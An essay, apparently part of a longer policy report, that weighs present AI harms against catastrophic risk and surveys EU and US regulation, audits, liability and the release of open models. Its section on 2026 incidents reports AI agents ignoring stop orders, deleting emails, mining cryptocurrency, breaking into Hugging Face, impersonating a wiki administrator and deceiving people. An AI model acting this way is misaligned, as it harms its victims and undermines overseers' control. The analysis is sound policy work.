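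This kind of help depends on what the alarmed politician asks for. A ban on superintelligence would do nothing for someone denied a loan by a biased program. Legislators who have passed one law against catastrophe may also feel they have dealt with AI and move on.

Better data would probably not end the dispute, because calling the warnings a "distraction" already implies that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will regard any time spent on it as wasted, even if that time would not otherwise have gone to AI's present harms, while someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would accept a little less work on problems such as deepfakes. Price, who holds neither extreme view but thinks the risk is high enough to take seriously, calls the quarrel between the two sides "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

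## Should present harms or possible catastrophes come first?

A minister with one budget and a small staff has to decide what to deal with first, even if Price is right that the quarrel is unnecessary. Some experts would start with present harms and others with catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on making society better at coping with whatever happens. Others doubt that the two kinds of risk are separate.

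### The case for present harms

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted what each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen for extra care from 18 to 47 percent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which cut the bias by 84 percent.

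Cases like this are the best argument for putting present harms first, because researchers can test a remedy in a way that nobody can test a plan to prevent human extinction. The researchers here could say who was losing out and by how much, change the program and measure again.

The people harmed also had little say. The Dutch tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk when looking for childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Those parents hadn't agreed to the software and gained nothing from it. A government that puts a danger that may never arrive ahead of such people is asking them to suffer again for other people's mistakes.

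In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic adds deaths in war to the present harms. He writes that the American military relied on Maven, a targeting tool made by the company Palantir, before a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Staff reportedly did hours of work in a few minutes and assumed that the tool would catch any errors. He also cites a CNN report that an American analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to help write about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot's output falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials found the mistake.

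Marcetic accepts that people should also worry about superintelligence. Grossman (2026) is more dismissive in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, which describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying but does not include a "digital demon that kills us all" among them.

The ship is an awkward example for anyone who wants to rank present harms above catastrophe, because an ordinary chatbot error led to a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt, but the story is frightening because a clash between the United States and China could turn nuclear, as Marcetic himself points out.

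The best objection to putting present harms first is that seeing a harm more clearly doesn't make it worse. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry girl in Mali as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Few would defend that as a rule for spending public money. The people a catastrophe would kill have also had no more say than the Dutch parents had. But this objection doesn't answer the point about testing. A government that can check whether a remedy works will waste less money on remedies that don't.

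### The case for catastrophe

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars. The survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for many millions of years, whereas the second would make that impossible.

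Parfit's ranking depends on treating the absence of people who would never be born as a loss, which many people don't do. They can still accept a weaker version of the argument, that nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone, whereas a hospital can replace a biased program and a government can compensate the parents it accused.

The other half of the case is that preparation has to start before there is proof. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) makes this argument without assuming that AI will change everything quickly. It cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 3.3 percent of the world's jobs are in the category most exposed to generative AI, and says scepticism about the speed and scale of change is justified. It still concludes that "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency."

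In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor using the example of the coronavirus. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that this prediction depended on several unproven assumptions, including that the virus would spread as well in other countries, and that most of the time the world doesn't change very quickly. The growthers were right. The group concludes that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety.

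One example can't show how often growthers are right. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm, and replies that it only asks people to use their best judgement under uncertainty. That is reasonable, but it no longer gives catastrophe priority, because someone's best judgement might be that the danger is small.

The argument also goes wrong when it relies on "even a tiny chance", as Coxon did on NPR. Moody (2026), reporting on the break-ins for Techdirt, filed his article under the joke heading "Pascal's-AI-wager". Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that any chance that God exists is worth betting on, because heaven is an infinite reward. But a tiny chance of a vast loss exists on both sides, since advanced AI might kill everyone, but it might also stop an engineered plague that would have done so. People who want to put catastrophe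 first therefore need to show that its probability is more than tiny and that a measure they propose would lower it.

Precautions also have downsides. In *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, published in The Indian Express, the corporate adviser Sridharan doubts the extinction estimates but supports precautions, partly because cautious governance "may cost some speed" if the warnings are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think the wrong precautions could do much more harm than that.

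### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They expect changes as large as those electricity brought, but over decades. A new AI method has to become a useful product, then people and organisations have to change how they work to use it, and each stage has its own speed limits. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad people study them.

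Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives "speculative" a narrower meaning than it has in most of the public debate. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then all but ruled it out. By contrast, no measurement today can show whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

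They conclude that governments should try to reduce the uncertainty and should deal with possible catastrophes mainly through resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the likely problems would then be the familiar ones of powerful technologies, such as inequality. For instance, a licensing system that only a few large companies could satisfy would further concentrate wealth and power.

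The AI Futures Project calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Unknown facts could also be decisive for both nuclear war and AI, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The group seems right that the difference is one of degree.

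The asteroid is also a poor argument for waiting. When the odds stood at 2 percent, astronomers pointed more telescopes at YR4. By that example, a speculative risk is one to investigate quickly. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to reduce uncertainty better than it fits the way many people use "speculative".

In September 2025 they clarified their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable, and that chatbots were already having effects that surprised most observers, such as "AI psychosis". Their main claim was that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They argued that this leaves many points at which to intervene, so people don't need to worry as much about how fast the systems improve. They thought this would hold even for AI that improved itself, because many of the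 limits on its power are external. They also wrote that keeping AI under control without first aligning it didn't "even seem particularly hard".

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the view that AI is normal in its effect on jobs but not on safety, and thought the dangers could justify extraordinary regulation. Nageswaran, in *Do humans know when to stop?*, reports a good reason to separate the two, from the journalist John Burn-Murdoch: an AI that succeeds at half its hacking attempts is already dangerous, while one that replaces a worker has to be right nearly all the time. The limits on how fast AI spreads therefore protect jobs much more than they protect computers.

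Narayanan and Kapoor agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson, they rely instead on better defences. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

- It restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.
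- It burdens companies whose tools could be misused, and not only the people who misuse them.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

In their view, trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands has all three, and would delay misuse only briefly because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Governments would then have to keep tightening the rules, and one cheaper training method could still make them ineffective. They recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

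They propose paying for many separate defences instead. Hospitals, schools and power companies could get help using AI to find their security flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, which would help protect against a dangerous virus whether or not an AI designed it.

This is a strong case against relying on a single barrier, but it has weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. If it is that hard to achieve, a government may have to choose between a crude restriction and doing very little. They also say resilience has the advantage of imposing no costs on AI companies. But somebody still has to pay for it, and a school that must defend itself against a company's product might reasonably ask the company to pay. Finally, nobody can recover from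 extinction, so resilience helps with that risk only if it stops an attack early.

Their latest reply to events, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, was published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026. They concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular tasks such as hacking. They write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they no longer make control sound easy. They call it "not a solved problem" and say it will need heavy investment to keep up with more capable agents. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies run themselves.

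This is a bigger change than they suggest. The 2025 clarification said that the speed of development was not a reason to worry because risks arise at deployment. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them. If systems can do damage during development, the pace of development matters more than the clarification implied.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

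The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. If she is right, present harms versus catastrophe is partly a false choice.

Sridharan describes a similar process, in which people gradually surrender their judgement until they are "responsible for decisions we no longer truly make". A person who approves a machine's decision may not understand it, be able to test it or have time to stop it. The staff who chose targets with Maven in a few minutes seem to have been in this position. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, the AI scientist Joshua Joseph adds that the danger may come from swarms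 of agents that are low-risk individually and do harm only together and over time.

The obvious objection is that societies also repair damage. Courts overturn bad decisions, banks refund the victims of fraud, and journalists expose fakes. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage to a society every year, and the society repairs a fixed share of the total. The damage then levels off at

total damage = new damage per year ÷ share repaired per year

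With a repair rate of 20 percent, the total stops growing at 50 units, a level people might live with indefinitely. Ordinary harms therefore don't have to add up to a catastrophe just because they continue.

But if the damage weakens the institutions that do the repairs, the repair rate may fall. At 5 percent, the same yearly harm adds up to 200 units, and if the rate keeps falling, the total keeps growing. So the accumulative view is most convincing for harms to courts, elections, journalism and education. Marcetic cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who write of "cognitive surrender" among students who let AI do their thinking. If that lasts, it could leave fewer people able to spot later errors. Credit card fraud, by contrast, can do a great deal of harm without making a society less able to deal with it.

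The accumulative view gives a reason to put some present harms ahead of others. But it needs a test for which harms those are, because otherwise a campaigner can describe almost any problem as a step towards collapse.

### Two invented programmes

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes.

*Programme A* deals with AI errors that kill 1,000 people a year. It prevents 20 percent of the deaths for ten years:

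1,000 × 0.2 × 10 = 2,000 lives saved

*Programme B* deals with an event that would kill one billion people and has a probability *p* of happening in those ten years. It lowers *p* by one part in 10,000, so that a probability of 2 percent, for example, would become 1.9998 percent:

1,000,000,000 × *p* ÷ 10,000 = 100,000 × *p* lives saved in expectation

The two programmes save the same number of lives on average when 100,000 × *p* = 2,000, so when *p* is 2 percent. If *p* is higher, B saves more. But nobody would know B's effect so exactly, and an estimate of it could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

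| How much B lowers *p* | Lives B saves in expectation | B is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| One part in 1,000 | 1,000,000 × *p* | 0.2% |
| One part in 10,000 | 100,000 × *p* | 2% |
| One part in 100,000 | 10,000 × *p* | 20% |

The experts argue in public mostly about *p*, but the table shows that tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce the problem, matters just as much. Someone who puts *p* at 10 percent should choose B if it is as effective as in the first two rows, but A if B is only as effective as in the last row. With B's effectiveness in the last row, two people who put *p* at 5 and 15 percent would both choose A despite their disagreement. An expert who wants money for preventing a catastrophe therefore has to explain what the money would achieve, as well as how bad the catastrophe would be.

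Using the middle row to settle the matter would be a mistake. If the three rows are equally likely, B lowers *p* by an average of one part in about 2,700, because the most optimistic row dominates, and the tie falls to about 0.5 percent. That result favours B, but officials should be suspicious of it, because anyone can improve a programme's average by adding an optimistic possibility that nobody can check.

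B might also make things worse, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about drastic policies. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that it lowers *p* by one part in 10,000 and a 40 percent chance that it raises *p* by the same amount. Its average benefit is a fifth as large, so the point at which the options tie rises to 10 percent.

After two years, officials could count the deaths under Programme A and cancel it if the number hadn't fallen. They could never observe Programme B reducing the risk from 2 to 1.9998 percent, but they could test parts of it, for example by checking whether a new monitoring system catches agents that try to leave a test environment. A programme made up of parts that can be tested is easier to defend than one that is supposed to work only during a disaster.

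### What expected value leaves out

At the tie, both programmes save about 2,000 lives on average. A will save about that many, while B has a one-in-500,000 chance of saving a billion people and will otherwise save nobody. A minister who understands the arithmetic can still reasonably prefer A because it is much more likely to save anyone at all, although a government in which every minister reasoned this way would never prepare for rare disasters.

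Expected value also doesn't account for who dies or why. The total for Programme A would be the same if the 1,000 yearly deaths fell on people at random or on patients whom a biased program had ranked too low. Many people would say the second group has a stronger claim, because somebody wronged them and somebody else saved money by it. One way to include this is to count each of those deaths double, which raises the value of *p* at which the programmes tie from 2 to 4 percent. But some philosophers reject such weights because they imply that large enough numbers can override a right. A government that runs the biased program itself has a duty to stop, whatever *p* is.

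The calculation also assumes that someone could know *p*. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't list all the events that might happen with the most advanced AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete. It proposes that analysts systematically imagine disasters and then estimate losses and probabilities for each. This could reveal dangers that nobody had considered, but the estimates would still leave out any that nobody imagined.

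Economists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity", and many people dislike it. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, even though there could be as many as 60 black balls.

An appeal to caution can't settle the ranking, because someone who dislikes ambiguity could choose either programme, depending on what they are cautious about. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percent. A minister who compares the fewest lives each programme might save will choose Programme A, whose benefits are better known, because B saves only 10 if *p* is 0.01 percent. Another minister, who focuses on the most deaths the country might face, will assume that *p* is 10 percent and choose B, which then prevents 10,000 deaths to A's 2,000.

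### What the break-ins of 2026 changed

Critics have often called loss of control speculative. Krueger argued in *Rogue AI is already here* (March 2026) that it was no longer speculative. He described three incidents from three consecutive weeks: an AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta while she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

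The cases that became public over the summer were more serious. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. They imitated the site's administrator by creating an account with a nearly identical name that used one Cyrillic letter. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people.

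People who study these events disagree about how to interpret them. Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two extremes, with some people seeing the beginnings of a machine civilisation and others an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software and exposed passwords. The evidence on the Hugging Face case includes more than 70,000 messages and files. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after Three Mile Island that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that accidents are bound to happen. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but says this is no reason to relax.

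It helps to divide loss of control into steps and ask which ones people have observed.

| Step | What the 2026 incidents show |
|---|---|
| Agents do things their operators didn't authorise | Yes, repeatedly |
| Agents get out of a test environment | Yes |
| Agents hide what they are doing | They tried, but left many traces |
| Agents move themselves to computers their makers don't control | Not in the Hugging Face break-in |
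| People are unable to stop them | No |
| Agents kill large numbers of people | No |

The fourth row matters a great deal. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the weights of the Hugging Face agents (the numbers that make up a neural network) stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Joseph says that shutting down a rogue agent takes three things: tracing the damage to an agent, finding the hardware it runs on, and having a way to force a shutdown. Tracing the damage was difficult at Hugging Face, which went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it. The other two were easy once OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, but they would be much harder if an agent had copied itself to computers in several countries.

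So it is no longer accurate to call loss of control speculative without saying which part is meant. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, the first three steps are no longer speculative, because nobody can now think their true probability is zero. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses more precise terms. It classes the presence of OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face as an "indication", meaning documented evidence that a worrying pattern is occurring in practice. Its warning scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, at which the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised.

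The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The less surprising they would have been in a world where AI never becomes that dangerous, the less they should change someone's estimate. Suppose, to invent numbers again, that such break-ins were 90 percent likely if AI is on course to kill everyone and 60 percent likely if it isn't, because careless security would produce them anyway. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent should then raise it to about 1.5 percent. Someone who had been sure that agents would never do such things without being told to should change their mind much more.

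Narayanan and Kapoor find some reassurance in the break-ins. They had predicted that AI's dangers would grow continuously, so that people would notice trouble before it became severe. The agents did attract worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is partly fair, but the public only knows about the agents that somebody caught, so the evidence would not include any that hid well. According to Moody, OpenAI also seems to have known about the wiki for months before it told anyone. Continuous growth can also be very fast. The AI Futures Project, which also expects no sudden jump, compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

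The break-ins have also made it harder to separate present harms from possible catastrophes. Hugging Face and the wiki's administrator are identifiable victims, the agents' messages are firm evidence, and engineers can test whether better controls would have stopped the break-ins. Anyone who puts present harms first for those reasons should now count attacks by AI agents among those harms.

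## What are governments acting on, and which measures serve both concerns?

A government can pass a law without settling which risks matter most, because people worried about different risks may support the same measure. Several academics developed this idea between 2018 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted attention for existing systems, and "futurists", who wanted it for radically transformative ones. He noted that both could appeal to the principle that all lives count equally, which is shared by people who oppose racial bias and many philosophers who put future generations first. Baum proposed a new division between "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and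 "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Societalists could then work together on professional norms, technical research and policy, whether they worried about the near term or the long term.

This division is less useful than it once was. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to benefit humanity, so by their stated aims they count as societalists, as do their fiercest critics. Baum's scheme also has no category for a company that builds AI to make money or to keep up with a rival.

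Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), argued that people were wrong to see immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, as unconnected to the risks of superhuman AI. The break-ins of July 2026 are stronger evidence for this than anything they could have cited in 2019, because Hugging Face was an identifiable victim of a failure of control. But the connection between the problems didn't stop researchers from quarrelling over which to put first, as they did over the pause letter four years after the article.

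In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found the labels "near-term" and "long-term" ambiguous and split them into four questions: whether the concern is about today's AI or much more advanced systems, whether the effects are immediate or far off, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Asking these separately helps with cases such as Amodei's swarm of agents, a danger that may be close but is disputed. Later events have weakened this proposal less than the other three.

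The most practical proposal came from Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), they borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The standard example is the list of human rights that the United Nations adopted in 1948. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on such a list, provided nobody asked them why. Stix and Maas thought that experts with near-term and long-term concerns could cooperate in the same way on selected AI policies.

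President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Narayanan credits with helping both camps, was roughly an agreement of this kind. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. So a politician who shares neither concern can still undo a measure that experts agree on. Agreement also tends to weaken when someone has to write the details, because people who want a rule for different reasons will want it to cover different things.

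### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has lasted longer than Biden's order and deals with both kinds of risk. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots now have to tell users that they are not human, and people who publish deepfakes have to label them.

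The companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models have further duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms they must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list clearly illustrates Stix and Maas's point, since people who fear extinction and people who fear discrimination can each find their concern in it.

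Duties for "high-risk" uses were due to begin on the same day. These uses include software that helps to choose job applicants, grade students, assess borrowers or guide the police. But in July the EU postponed the start to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports, so job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections. European laws against discrimination still apply, but applicants who can't see how a program works will find it hard to prove that it discriminated against them.

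The rules on loss of control, by contrast, started on schedule. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the other rules were delayed because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that check compliance. This had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. Legislators write preambles to justify what they have already decided, so this explanation may be incomplete, but the text contains no sign that work on catastrophic risk took time or staff away from the delayed rules.

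The same regulation strengthened some protections. It lets more companies and public bodies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. It also bans "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. Public anger had grown after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, produced such images, including some of Sweden's deputy prime minister.

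The ban, which started on 2 December 2026, covers sellers in two situations:

1. They intend the system to make such images, or to make child sexual abuse material.
2. They don't intend it, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of the system, and the seller has no adequate safeguards.

The ban also covers anyone who deliberately uses an AI system for this purpose. A company can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the 3 percent maximum for a provider of an advanced model that neglects its duties on loss of control, so on this point at least, European legislators punish a present harm more severely than a failure to prepare for a possible catastrophe.

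On the day the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to research by a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies towards better safeguards. The ban will be hardest to enforce against websites based outside the EU.

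### The United States

American federal policy relies on voluntary measures, and most of it is about hacking. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

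The order is also meant to get better cyber defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the order contains nothing about discrimination, jobs or loss of control.

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

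1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

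Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if those controls did what the company intended. Still, the signatories made a commitment that outsiders can now hold against them, and the text allows that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law.

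Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, want to go much further. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. The bill includes prison sentences for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the law.

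The bill's biggest problem may be its definition of superintelligence. According to the summary, the term includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could do so with easy modifications. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that models already on sale qualify, since they write software, prove theorems and pass professional exams. Bostrom's definition is far stricter, and people who would ban what he describes may not want to ban today's models.

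Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. When Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill.

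American states have done more about present harms, and the federal government has opposed some of their efforts. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Center Square's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that in May Governor Newsom told California's agencies to study responses to job losses from AI, such as giving residents a stake in funds that earn money from the technology.

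| Risk | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with advanced AI | Duties in force | Voluntary testing, and the accord |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Duties in force | The accord |
| Loss of control | Duties in force | The accord, in part; a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Discrimination in hiring and lending | AI Act duties postponed to December 2027 | Opposes Colorado's law in court |
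| Sexual deepfakes | Tools banned since 2 December 2026 | A 2025 law against publishing them |
| Job loss | No duties in the AI Act | No law; California is studying options |

Mollick could fairly complain that neither government has a plan for jobs, but in Washington, talk of extinction is probably not the reason. The June order came three months before Coxon resigned, and it covers extinction no better than unemployment. The main worry behind it was hacking, which can be a present harm when attackers steal a patient's records and a catastrophe if they shut down a country's power supply.

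### What an audit can find

Independent audits appeal to people on both sides, but they have different tests in mind, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. An auditor of hiring software compares how often it selects people from different groups. If it accepts 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. An auditor of an advanced model might try to get it to escape from a test environment or explain how to make a virus more contagious.

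The accord's auditors would be looking for the second sort of problem, so they would probably have missed the biased hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. They might have caught the faulty setup that gave Anthropic's models access to the internet, but they could still miss a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it.

Since 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers there and found published audits from only 18. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software falls under the law, so nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking it. To avoid this problem, an audit law for advanced AI would need a regulator to decide which models it covers.

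### Reports, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Incident reports could have revealed OpenAI's takeover of the German-language wiki months earlier, depending on how an incident was defined. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury. An agent that breaks into another company and hurts nobody might not qualify. The EU's AI Act has a broader definition for advanced models, which includes deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A regulator using that definition would hear about more near misses and some cases of discrimination.

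But someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. The victim of a voice-cloning fraud usually finds out when the money is gone, but a woman rejected by a biased hiring program has no way of knowing that a man with the same record got an interview. Discrimination of this kind shows up in statistics, so audits are much better than incident reports at finding it.

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it does, which gives it a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. It works best when the victim is identifiable, the cause is clear and the defendant has enough money to pay. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

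Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows beyond what a company can pay. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and the company responsible has $100 billion. The company could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it has too little financial reason to be careful. After extinction, there would be no court to hold it liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system does a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Under his proposal, OpenAI might owe Hugging Face far more than the cost of cleaning up its computers. But judges would then have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which experts can't agree on.

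Whistleblower protection helps when employees know something that outsiders don't. An engineer who learned that their company had kept quiet about a rogue AI agent could tell a regulator without losing their job. California's law protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but an employee who found that a model was biased against disabled applicants would have to rely on other laws.

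Such protection would not have made much difference to Coxon, who was free to speak and was mostly repeating an opinion that colleagues already shared. It also does little about harms that insiders don't recognise. Outside researchers found the bias in the hospital program because they had the data to compare patients' predicted needs with their actual health. To catch such errors, regulators have to give outsiders access to data as well as protect insiders.

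### Where the two concerns pull apart

The two concerns do conflict over the open release of models. When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can examine it for bias, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to a technology company, and small firms can compete with large ones. People concerned with present harms therefore have reasons to want more open models. But users can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, which troubles people concerned with catastrophe.

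The conflict is not simply between present and future harms, however. Some nudification tools use image generators that anyone can download. The Digital Omnibus allows for this by taking into account how a provider released its system when assessing the provider's response to misuse. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block a new method of misuse within hours, whereas one that has published its model can only fix the next version. A workable compromise is to base the rule on what a model can do. A model that writes poetry or reads X-rays might be safe to publish, while one that can hack into power stations is not. But regulators would have to test models before release, because testing them afterwards would be too late.

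A pause in training has different drawbacks. It would delay any good the next models might do, perhaps in medicine, and leave today's models in use, so a bank could keep using a biased program and a nudification website could stay online. Sanders has tried to address both concerns in another way. A draft of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* from March 2026 would have halted the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. That gives people who want protection from present harms bargaining power, but it could also block a data centre that a hospital needs.

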